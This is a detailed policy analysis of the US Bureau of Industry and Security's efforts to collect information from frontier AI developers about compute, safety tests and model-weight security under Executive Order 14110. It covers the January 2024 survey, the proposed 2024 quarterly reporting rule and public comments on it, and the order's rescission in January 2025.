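Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first known model above the order's reporting threshold, estimating that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after Trump rescinded the order. A training run of that size takes weeks or months, so xAI probably did most of the work while the reporting requirement still applied.

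Two other models are likely members of the group:

- **Grok 4**, also from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26. An undated overview by Epoch AI calls it the largest known training run.
- **Claude Opus 4**, from Anthropic, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels this estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which extends to both sides of the line.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appears on the mid-2025 list at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, but the estimate is imprecise. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate were too low by that factor, the model would be above the threshold. Epoch gave no figure for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

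Epoch's published estimates put two models clearly over the threshold and a third probably over it. The real number in December 2026 must be considerably higher. Epoch's November dashboard shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one. These forecasts cover publicly announced models worldwide, and one developer may account for several, so 30 models would not necessarily mean more than the 15 companies BIS allowed for. Many companies no longer publish the information needed for an exact count. BIS would have had it, at least for American developers, if its quarterly rule had taken effect.

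### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The Center for Data Innovation supported collecting data on the AI industry but thought BIS was wrong to base the reporting requirement on training compute. It argued that some models trained with a great deal of compute might pose far less threat than better-performing models trained with less. It wanted BIS to set thresholds based on performance and revise them as AI improved. It also pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute, another part of Commerce, had published draft guidelines that July that recommended assessing risk by capability.

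OpenAI's GPT-5 soon became a good example of the problem the Center had described. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it at useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage that follows pre-training on the main body of data. Epoch roughly estimates that new techniques for teaching models to reason let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

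Epoch also found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Three times Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is 6.3 × 10^25 operations, well short of the threshold. So for much of this period, a developer could have had one of the world's best models without having a finished model to report. Larger training runs also did not always produce markedly better models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

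Missing a small, capable model is the worse mistake for weight security, because its files are quicker to copy than a giant model's and a thief can run them on cheaper hardware.

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, using the arithmetic above, because it has to choose the model's size, the amount of data and the hardware by then. It can't test a model's ability to help make bioweapons until the model exists. The six-month look-ahead in the proposed rule depended on this difference. In April, a company could tell BIS about a training run planned for September, but it could not say how dangerous the resulting model would be. If BIS had waited for a performance score, the weights would already have existed, perhaps with poor protection, and it would have been too late to ask how the company planned to keep intruders out of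 the training process. A performance threshold might also tempt a company to put off the tests that would bring it under the rule.

Compute also gives some indication of capability. Models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks, which is why Epoch calls compute a useful proxy, even though its own research supplies much of the evidence against it. And because the threshold only decided which developers would receive questions, including a harmless model was a tolerable error that would have meant some extra paperwork for its developer.

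The timing argument holds only for planned models. Once a model exists, its developer can test it, and there is little reason to ignore a dangerous result just because the training run was small. Commerce could have kept the compute threshold for plans and added a capability test for finished models. Section 4.2(b) would probably have allowed this, since the "technical conditions" it mentioned were not limited to compute. The Center asked BIS to shift from compute to capability, which would have fixed the gap in coverage but lost the advance notice.

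Updating the compute threshold would not have resolved the issue either. Better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but it would also need to rise as growing budgets pushed more models over it. BIS seems to have been thinking of this growth when it wrote that future updates might limit how many additional companies had to report. A higher threshold would have kept the list of companies short but left out more of the efficient models whose weights were worth stealing.

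## The January 2024 survey and what the government learned

BIS seems to have collected information under section 4.2(a) only once. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. At least some companies completed the survey, and officials later described the responses in general terms. But BIS does not appear to have published any findings about who held model weights or how well companies protected them.

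### The announcement

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the survey that same Friday at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She said Commerce was using the DPA to make companies report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data for officials to review. She also mentioned the separate plan for cloud companies to report foreign customers, which the Washington Examiner covered in *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*.

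Her published remarks do not mention weights. A same-day summary by the law firm Akin, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), comes closest but misstates the requirement. It says companies had to give "information on the ownership of data being fed to the model". The order required companies to report who owned the trained model's weights, not who owned the training data.

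The White House's own announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), was published on Monday, January 29. It said that developers now had to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results", and large computing clusters. It also did not mention weights, or say that Commerce was collecting the information through a survey. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's note from September, describes the connection between the reporting and the survey as newly apparent, although Raimondo had used the word "survey" in January.

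Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, explained in an interview that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to meet a safety standard before release. Buchanan's remark somewhat supports Mehra's suspicion that the administration was thinking more about regulation than about the defense industry.

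Boak also reported that the companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two developers could therefore have tested for the same danger in different ways and sent results to BIS that nobody could compare. Answers about weight security would have had the same problem, because the order set no standard for describing it.

### What BIS put on record

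BIS gave the survey's date and described its recipients in the preamble to its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2024. It also wrote that it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". Taken literally, that phrase covers information about the ownership, possession and protection of model weights.

Another passage in the preamble also suggests that the survey covered weights. Companies that had already submitted complete information through the survey would have had to report only additions or changes under the new rule. Because that rule required BIS to ask about weights, this arrangement would have made little sense if the survey had skipped the subject, since there would have been no earlier answers to update. BIS therefore very probably asked about weights in January 2024, even though neither Raimondo nor the White House mentioned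 it.

The same passage suggests the survey collected less than Raimondo had promised. If companies had been telling BIS about every new model since January, they would not later have needed to report changes "since the survey". BIS seems to have received one set of answers from each company, describing its situation in early 2024. BIS may have learned nothing through the survey about weights companies produced or moved later that year.

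The Bureau of Industry and Security called the January survey a "pilot survey" in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The January announcements had not presented it as a trial, and companies had to answer it either way. The release contains no findings from the survey. The trade news site MeriTalk nevertheless attributed one to it, apparently by misreading a sentence that predicts how vital the information reported under the proposed rule would be.

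In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed paperwork to renew its general clearance for industry surveys. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the studies conducted since the previous renewal, alongside ones on older chips and flu vaccines. BIS gives no date for the assessment, but judging by its title and the period, it is probably the January 2024 survey.

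The 2025 filing also describes how BIS normally runs a survey:

1. It circulates a draft to government and university experts and to companies in the industry, as a field test.
2. It sends each recipient a personalized letter signed by BIS management, with a fact sheet and directions to a questionnaire in Excel or PDF form.
3. It analyzes the answers and produces a final report, usually 12 to 18 months after the formal request for the study.

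The survey came less than three months after the order, so BIS had little time for a field test. That may be one reason it later spoke of a pilot.

BIS's usual questionnaire is also a poor fit for weight security. It relies on drop-down menus and check boxes, asks for three years of past data and an estimate for one year ahead, and keeps open-ended questions to a minimum because they take respondents the longest and yield the least. This format works for counting employees or suppliers. A check box can record that a company encrypts its weights, but not who holds the keys or whether an unencrypted copy is on a contractor's server. BIS does add special questions for some industries and may well have done so for AI.

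### What officials said they received

The fullest official account of the results is a single sentence in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), issued on October 30, the first anniversary of the order. The White House wrote that companies had notified Commerce of the results of their red-team safety tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. Commerce repeated the sentence word for word in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), so its statement does not independently confirm the White House's account.

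In that sentence, officials mentioned the test results in clause C, the plans in clause A and the separate duty to report clusters. They left out the security and custody requirements, which are all of clause B and the part of clause A about protecting the training process.

At least one company must have had weights that BIS could have asked about, because companies reported red-team results and a red team needs a model to test. Any such model has weights, even if it is unfinished or falls below the compute threshold. The fact that almost no finished model exceeded that threshold in 2024 does not mean that companies had no weights to report.

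Officials may have considered the subject too sensitive or too dull for a press release, or the answers may have been too limited to publicize. Sensitivity or dullness seems the likelier reason, because officials had consistently put safety tests first since January, but the published statements do not settle it. They also mention only that companies "notified" Commerce, so it is unclear whether anyone there assessed the answers.

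Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a law firm's note on the proposed rule, says that Commerce had already collected initial responses from "major AI developers and compute providers". It cites no source, but the firm used the January surveys as one basis for predicting what BIS would ask under the rule, so its lawyers may have seen a copy or heard about one from a client. BIS itself described the recipients only as model developers. The two descriptions are compatible, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft both develop models and rent out computing power.

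### What remains unknown

No copy of the questionnaire seems to have surfaced. BIS wrote in the preamble that the public can find earlier surveys under the same clearance, and their background materials, on a government website. The AI questionnaire may be there under a title that makes it hard to find. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether BIS asked for a full inventory of copies or only whether the company owned its weights, which would have produced very different information about custody.

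BIS did not name the survey's recipients or say how many there were. It chose them based on whether they were developing or planning potential dual-use models, so its estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds is not a count of recipients.

The response rate is unknown too. BIS mentioned companies that "completed the survey" but did not say whether any had refused or sent incomplete answers. In its 2025 filing, BIS assumed, when estimating costs, that 75% of companies return its surveys. That figure reflects studies of thousands of firms, many of them small. A handful of large AI developers with legal departments would probably respond at a higher rate, particularly when the White House was publicly announcing that they had to answer. No subpoena or prosecution over the survey has come to light.

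It is also unclear who read the answers. BIS usually works at the request of another agency, which then has an interest in the results. Its *U.S. Air Force Supply Chain Survey and Assessment*, for example, was done in partnership with the Air Force's own sustainment center. The president ordered the AI survey, and BIS named no partner. In the 2025 filing, BIS promises not to share answers outside government except in aggregate, which would still allow sharing them within government. It is not public whether the intelligence agencies or the US AI Safety Institute saw anything.

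The number of people reading the responses matters because judging a company's defenses against state hackers takes specialists. In estimating the government's costs for the 2025 filing, BIS assumed four full-time employees for all its surveys, with up to three assessments under way at once. That estimate is generic, and BIS may have brought in other people for AI. If it did not, it could have filed the descriptions of weight security without being able to judge whether the security was any good.

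Officials also announced no decision based on the answers. Mayer Brown expected reports to inform further export controls on AI, but it was referring to reports under the proposed rule, not to the survey answers.

Congress and the courts added little. At a Commerce budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Raimondo why the DPA was an appropriate authority for the reporting requirement. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group that opposed the requirement, quotes the exchange. Raimondo answered that modern defense depends on AI, chips, satellites and drones as well as "tanks and missiles". She did not mention the survey's findings in the quoted passage. Obernolte referred to the companies "you're proposing to apply this requirement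 to", although BIS had already applied it to them five months earlier.

The same group had sued Commerce and NIST under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) announced the case on January 26, 2024, by coincidence the day of the survey. The suit could not have produced any survey answers because it concerned a November 2023 request about why the administration had invoked emergency powers. The complaint by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) is also dated January 10, before any company had received a questionnaire.

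### Why there are no published findings on weight security

The most likely reason is the confidentiality rule in section 705(d). In its 2025 filing, BIS commits to aggregating all data before publication and to using the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to resist information requests.

Aggregation protects companies when there are hundreds of them but works badly for a handful, so BIS could hardly have published a useful statistic about weight security without revealing something about individual respondents. If four developers had answered and BIS had reported that three of them had a program against insider threats, a thief looking for the developer without one would have had only three companies to consider, because Anthropic had already published evidence of its program. With two respondents, each could have worked out the other's answer by subtracting its own.

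Timing may also help explain why there was no final report. BIS usually takes 12 to 18 months, so counting from January 26, 2024, the report would have been due between late January and late July 2025. Trump rescinded the order six days before that period began. If BIS counted from the order itself, the period began in October 2024, but most of it still fell under the new administration. The lack of a report when Biden left office was therefore normal for BIS and does not suggest that officials were hiding something.

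Confidentiality explains only part of what is missing. BIS could have published the blank questionnaire, which contains no company's secrets. It could also have said how many companies received the survey, how many replied, and whether all of them had answered the questions about weights. None of this would have helped a thief much, and it would have let Congress judge whether the government was getting what the order required. Companies could also have described their own answers, since section 705(d) restricts only officials.

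### What the proposed rule says about the survey

The order called for continuing reports, so BIS needed more than a single survey whatever the companies told it. Its decision to seek a permanent rule is therefore not evidence that the survey revealed poor security or that the answers were reassuring.

The preamble's case for asking about cybersecurity is no more revealing, since BIS could have written all of it before reading any survey responses. BIS relied on the public dataset by Rahman and colleagues instead of its own survey even to show how few models crossed the compute threshold. It may have had better information that it could not quote.

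BIS probably found the survey workable, since it proposed to ask about the same subjects four times a year. It also extended the rule to "any other companies" with models or clusters of the relevant size, which suggests it thought the survey had missed some developers or that new ones would appear. Some of the technical details in the proposal, such as how to count a combined multiplication and addition, may have come from questions that engineers raised while filling in the survey, but BIS could have thought of them without help.

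Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said in the September press release that the new requirement "would help us understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems". This suggests that BIS did not think it knew enough more than seven months after the survey went out, though an official promoting a rule would say something like this in any case.

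## The quarterly reporting rule proposed in September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a regulation, section 702.7, that would replace its one-off survey with regular reporting. Companies above the compute thresholds would send BIS a short notice every quarter and then answer any questions BIS sent back. Any information about model weights would come in those answers. The government would have learned of most large training runs before they began, but the rule had no provision for the theft of model weights.

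### The reporting cycle

Under the text in the Federal Register, the cycle would have worked like this:

1. By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, a company emails BIS if it is carrying out a training run or acquiring a computing cluster above the thresholds, or plans to within six months. A notice sent on April 15 covers plans up to October 15.
2. BIS replies with questions and with instructions for filing the answers. It has no deadline for doing so.
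3. The company answers within 30 calendar days of receiving the questions.
4. If BIS finds a notice or an answer incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 each time it falls short again.
5. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it may ask for more time.
6. A company with nothing left to report confirms this by email in each of the next seven quarters. After that it can stop writing until it has something new.

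Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and an American developer with no large models decided that March to train one. The training run uses more than 10^26 operations and lasts from August 1 to October 30. Suppose also that BIS always sends its questions a week after the notice.

| Date | Step | What BIS learns about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | Notice of the August run | Nothing |
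| May 22 | First answers due | Planned protections at most |
| May 29 | BIS finds the answers incomplete | Nothing |
| June 12 | Corrected answers due | Perhaps more about the plans |
| June 16 | BIS asks for a clarification | Nothing |
| June 23 | Clarification due | Perhaps more about the plans |
| July 15 | Second notice | Nothing |
| August 21 | Second answers due, three weeks into training | Possibly who holds the unfinished weights |
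| October 15 | Third notice | Nothing |
| November 21 | Third answers due, three weeks after training ends | First account of the finished weights |
| January 15, 2026 | Fourth notice, because training continued into October | Nothing |
| February 21 | Fourth answers due | Changes since November |
| April 15, 2026 to October 15, 2027 | Seven quarterly affirmations | Probably nothing |

The government would therefore first learn about actual weights in either August or November, depending on whether a half-trained model counts as a dual-use foundation model, which BIS did not address. A developer that already had such a model could expect questions about its weights in the first round. The regulation refers to the weights of "any" dual-use foundation models and defines those models by capability, so notice of one large run might also have exposed a company's older and smaller models to questions.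 However, BIS wrote in the preamble that it intended the requirements to apply to models that met the technical conditions.

The rule was weakest on custody in its affirmations. Under the preamble, a company that had stopped training would affirm that nothing had changed since its last report, but the regulation itself would have required it to affirm only that it had no "applicable activities", meaning training runs and clusters above the thresholds. Our developer could give a business partner a full copy of its weights in June 2026 and truthfully send the affirmation in July. The transfer would count as a change under the preamble's wording, but only the regulation would have bound the company. This gap matters less for the leading developers, which are nearly always training something and would have received new questions every quarter.

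### Who commented

BIS took comments until October 11, 2024, in docket BIS-2024-0047. The developers and cloud providers most likely to fall under the rule seem to have commented mainly through trade associations, though Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models, filed its own comment. AI safety groups, which mostly wanted the rule to go further, and defenders of open-source software also commented.

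BIS specifically asked for advice on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the answers, but not on what to ask about model weights.

### How often and at what cost

BIS estimated that the companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. For 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each per year, or 83 per quarter. BIS did not publish a breakdown of the estimate.

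Three trade associations said the estimate of the work required was too low. CCIA, whose members are computer and internet companies, said it "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association made the same complaint in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), citing its members' experience. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives the most concrete reason. A company would have to coordinate the people who run its computing infrastructure, build and test its models, and forecast customers' demand for computing power, along with the lawyers who support them all.

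None of the three offered its own figure. The Chamber also misread BIS's estimate, taking 333 hours as the maximum for each company. It is the minimum, because BIS estimated a fixed total of 5,000 hours for between zero and 15 companies. If only five companies had to report, the estimate would allow 1,000 hours each.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argues instead that the cost of reporting is minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running the clusters. The advocacy group seems right. If engineers and lawyers cost $300 an hour, 333 hours of work a year would cost about $100,000. If the work took five times as long, it would cost $500,000, well under 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

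The trade associations cited the reporting burden in arguing for fewer reports. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted only annual reports. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer BIS's questions and said BIS would struggle to review so much material every quarter, which is plausible given how few people seem to work on the agency's surveys.

BIS chose quarterly notices because they would give the government timely information on a schedule companies could plan around. Companies had to report plans only six months ahead, so an annual notice would have given the government no warning of training runs planned for the other half of the year. Notices every six months would have been just frequent enough to close that gap, but the answers about weights could then have been up to six months out of date, compared with about three under BIS's schedule.

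Some commenters thought even quarterly notices could be too slow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley, found the schedule generally appropriate but wanted the interval to follow the typical length of large training runs. It also noted that a developer could start a risky run just after filing a notice. If a company decided on April 16 to train a model immediately, BIS would not learn of it until July 15, 90 days later. A run just large enough to be reportable takes about a month on a cluster just large enough to be reportable, so the company could have finished the model and distributed copies of the weights before its notice was due. MIRI proposed requiring companies to report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week.

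Twice-yearly reports with MIRI's prompt notice might have served the government better than quarterly reports without it, and cost the companies less. No commenter seems to have proposed this combination.

### What BIS would ask

The proposed regulation's provision on weights repeats clause B of the order almost word for word. BIS did not say what counted as possession or how much detail it expected about security, so companies would find out when they received its questions.

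BIS copied the order so closely that it kept a mistake in the clause on red-teaming, which covers measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, pointed out in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that a high score on such a test can mean the model is better at helping to build a biological weapon. It suggested changing the wording to "improve safety".

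BIS also went beyond the order. Section 4.2(a)(i) has only three clauses, but in the preamble BIS listed a fourth, catch-all topic, covering safety, reliability and national security risks, among the things the section "mandates". Under the proposed rule, BIS's questions "may not be limited to" these four topics. The legal research group LawAI observed that this phrase would give BIS extremely broad and flexible powers to gather information.

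Companies disliked this uncertainty. CCIA asked BIS to write a standard questionnaire in open consultation with industry and to collect only essential data. SIIA wanted BIS to keep strictly to national defense. The Chamber said the proposal lacked the detail companies needed to comply. All three asked whether companies had to keep reporting a model or cluster that was already on file and still running. The same ambiguity affects the affirmations. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, also asked BIS to clarify what information it required.

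The word "planned" was also unclear. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, asked whether it would cover an early idea inside a startup that had no resources to carry it out. BIS had not defined a plan in the rule, although it had defined "knowledge," a word that the reporting requirements never use.

SIIA's complaints contain rare details of the January 2024 survey, which some of its members had apparently seen. SIIA asked for more room for open-ended answers and said that BIS would need to revise "the set of benchmarks collected to assess general performance". It also objected to questions that focused on a "pause" in development, or that overstated the role of external evaluators in deciding whether a model was fit to release. These complaints suggest that the survey covered benchmarks, pauses and external evaluation. SIIA did not mention any question about weights.

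In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the youth advocacy group Encode Justice praises BIS's ability to change the questions, arguing that the rule would otherwise be obsolete within two or three generations of models. That is a good reason to keep the questionnaire out of the regulation, but BIS could still have published a draft alongside the rule.

MIRI and METR did propose specific questions about weight security. MIRI wanted companies to describe

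- who could access the weights and the company's secret training methods;
- how it checked the backgrounds of new employees;
- what happened when people with access to sensitive information left;
- how it divided information between teams;
- any recent security incidents or near-misses.

METR suggested a checklist based on RAND's five security levels, in which a company would mark each measure RAND recommends as "adopted or not adopted". This would have given BIS comparable answers, which the order's wording could not guarantee. A company could not have responded with only a general description of its security culture.

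### A theft between reports

Only training runs and computing clusters would have triggered a notice, so companies would not have had to give one when weights were stolen. A company would have had to correct an answer that was incomplete when filed, but not update one that later became untrue.

Suppose that on December 1, 2025, ten days after our developer described its finished weights to BIS, an intruder copies them. In its next notice, on January 15, the developer has to report only training runs and clusters. Its next answers are due on February 21, 82 days after the theft, and BIS learns of the theft then only if it has asked a question that covers it. BIS could have asked about security incidents every quarter under its fourth topic. If the theft instead happened in the summer of 2026, when the developer was sending only affirmations, BIS might never learn of it through the rule.

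BIS did not explain why the rule omitted incident reports, which Biden's order had not asked for either. BIS may also have felt limited by its legal authority, since a duty to report incidents within days looks less like a study of industry than a quarterly questionnaire does. The omission is still odd, because BIS justified the rule partly by the need to prevent "the theft or misuse" of models by foreign adversaries.

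Several commenters asked for faster notice between reports, but mainly of what models could do:

- For the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, proposed one week's notice of unforeseen dual-use capabilities.
- Palisade Research, an AI safety group, proposed five days for major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defense.
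- IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that BIS request extra reports on rapid breakthroughs.
- Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before or after a large training run began, and in the two weeks before a model's release.

Encode Justice mentioned theft, saying it wanted the government to know that developers were "responsibly protecting their technologies from theft or tampering by foreign actors". But its extra reporting windows were tied to training and release, and a theft might happen at another time. MIRI came closest to proposing prompt notice of a theft. Its question about incidents would have covered "unauthorized access attempts or data leaks", but in a regular report. It also proposed prompt notice of "potentially risky developments", which was broad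 enough to include a theft, although the example it gave was an unplanned training run.

BIS could have fixed this omission by requiring companies to report any known or suspected copying of a reportable model's weights within, say, 72 hours. Unlike the quarterly reports, this rule would have required no filing in a quarter without an incident.

A company might still hide a theft, or not want to look for one. Chaudhry, Palisade and IAPS all wanted a channel through which employees could report to BIS directly. Palisade would also have had companies affirm that their non-disclosure agreements did not prevent this, and had BIS interview employees every quarter. More generally, the rule gave BIS no way to check the answers it received, a weakness these proposals address. An engineer could have told BIS, for example, that the company's access logs had been switched off for a month, which a questionnaire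 was unlikely to reveal.

### Open models

BIS's questions assume a company that keeps its weights private. Mozilla said the discussion of cybersecurity was "clearly tailored to companies with private code bases". It asked what the rule would require of an American who contributed in their free time to an open-source project that later crossed the threshold. Such a volunteer might not know who started the project, where that person lived or what the plans were. The Center for Data Innovation, which had objected that the concepts of ownership and possession fit these projects badly, warned that central reporting could discourage people from taking part. It asked BIS to adjust the requirements for open models but did not say how.

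BIS thought every affected entity was a well-resourced technology company, and METR also expected the rule to reach few organizations, if any. The volunteer contributor Mozilla described was therefore unlikely to exist in practice. The proposed text left some doubt because its definitions covered individuals and informal groups. But the reporting duty fell on those conducting a training run, and someone who contributes a few hundred lines of code is not obviously doing that, which a final rule could have clarified in one sentence.

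Questions about weight security become much less relevant once a developer publishes its model. Before release, they matter as much as they do for any other developer, because the developer may hold the finished weights privately for months while it tests them, and may decide from the results not to publish. Protecting the training process arguably matters more for an open model, since tampering would affect every user who downloaded a copy.

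Mozilla also argued that openness can improve security because more people look for flaws. This is true of flaws in code and in a model's behavior, but it has little bearing on keeping weights secret. Mozilla more usefully suggested that BIS share what it learned about threats and vulnerabilities with companies and open-source developers. Under the proposed rule, information would go only to the government.

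### A central file of laboratories' defenses

A spy who broke into BIS might learn how every leading American AI developer guarded its weights and which of them did it worst, whereas breaking into one company might reveal only how that company did it.

BIS planned to receive notices at an ordinary email address, ai_reporting@bis.doc.gov, but had not decided how companies would send the more sensitive answers. Nearly everyone who commented on this disliked email. SIIA cited "recent breaches affecting government-held information" and criticized emailing an encrypted attachment and then its password in a second email, since an intruder in the inbox would have both. The objection is so specific that it may describe how companies had returned the January survey, though SIIA did not say so.

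Most of the proposed remedies were standard. METR suggested that BIS restrict access to the messages and publish an encryption key so that only authorized staff could read them. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated environment, and pointed to the web portal where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, collects software suppliers' attestations about their security practices. CCIA asked BIS to publish its security protocols in the rule. BIS could have adopted any of these without weakening the reporting requirement.

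All three trade associations also asked about an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. BIS had a fairly good answer, since section 705(d) and its own regulations made every response confidential. An explicit exemption would have added some reassurance, but it would not have protected the responses from foreign espionage.

SIIA and CCIA called for data minimization, meaning that BIS should collect no more than it needed. MIRI accepted that the information was dangerous but said its sensitivity should not excuse "insufficient reporting or oversight". It proposed three tiers of secrecy and thought that "the locations of model weights and details of cybersecurity measures" probably belonged in the highest, alongside secret training methods. Under its proposal, test results could go to other agencies, and low-risk information could circulate more widely. MIRI also said that BIS needed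 staff with the expertise to judge the security information it received.

IAPS wanted BIS to share safety- and security-critical information with other bodies and perhaps act as a clearing house for it. Such sharing is compatible with MIRI's tiers, but each additional recipient is another place the file could leak from.

Minimizing the detail in reports can make oversight harder, because officials often need the same details that would help a thief to judge whether a company's defenses are adequate. METR's checklist illustrates the problem. A list of RAND's recommended measures, marked to show which ones the company had not adopted, would be very useful to officials and equally useful to a thief. BIS could have reduced this risk by leaving the detailed records with the companies, using its inspection power to send cleared specialists to read them there, and keeping only its conclusions.

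The trade associations were right that BIS should not have collected this material by email. Their objections justified better storage and more careful questions. None of the three argued that the risk was a reason to drop the questions about weights.

### What happened to the rule

An agency normally answers public comments when it issues the final rule, but BIS never issued one. It had 101 days to do so between the close of comments and the change of administration on January 20, 2025.

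BIS intended to finalize the reporting rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), published on December 30, reproduces the government's fall 2024 list of planned regulations, which places the rule at the "Final Rule Stage". A framework for controlling exports of advanced AI chips was at the same stage, and BIS issued it in January 2025. Officials seem to have given the chip controls priority.

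The reporting rule remained on the regulatory agenda after Trump rescinded the order it was meant to carry out. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), the spring 2025 agenda still listed it at the final rule stage. That report appeared in September 2025, more than seven months after the rescission. The same agenda included an entry for rescinding the chip framework, so the new administration had revised at least some of Biden's AI entries.

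The reporting rule's listing on the agenda is weak evidence that anyone at BIS still planned to issue it. Entries can stay on the agenda for years, and the same list included export controls that BIS had first issued in October 2022 and still had not finalized. Officials may simply have carried the reporting rule forward.

The reporting rule's status after that is less certain. It does not seem to be among the trade-related entries, pending or withdrawn, in the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, but this is weak evidence about its status because it was not really a trade rule. No formal notice of withdrawal appears to have been published.

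The rule most likely remains a dormant proposal that BIS neither completed nor formally withdrew. It did not lapse, because a proposed rule has no expiry date. BIS could not issue the 2024 text unchanged, since the proposal cites Executive Order 14110 as part of its legal authority.

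## The January 2025 rescission and its legal effect

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. This ended the instruction that had led BIS to ask about model weights but left in place the law that allowed it to do so. Neither Trump nor the White House mentioned weight security when explaining the decision.

### From campaign promise to rescission

Trump promised to "cancel" the order as early as December 2023, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He complained there about censorship, which is unrelated to section 4.2(a). The Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise in its July 8, 2024, platform, which called the order "dangerous" and objected to "Radical Leftwing ideas" in AI development.

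Some of Trump's supporters had objections more closely related to the reporting requirement. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a member of Meta's board, had criticized Biden for using computing power to decide which models the government would scrutinize. Andreessen feared that "onerous regulations" would hold American companies back while China advanced. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had discussed policy proposals with Trump over dinner.

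On January 20, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order takes up one line of the text published in the Federal Register (2025). Trump gave reasons only for the list as a whole. He wrote that the Biden administration had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in the government, and he cited diversity programs, border policy and climate policy. He didn't mention AI. He also didn't connect the word "illegal" to any particular order, so it isn't clearly a reference to the argument over the Defense Production Act.

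Trump dealt with AI directly three days later in Executive Order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that some existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation", and that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House criticized "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for companies. These presumably included the reports to Commerce, but the White House did not specify which ones it meant.

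The fact sheet also wrongly credits the January 23 order with revoking Biden's. Trump referred in that order to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that he rescinded it on January 20.

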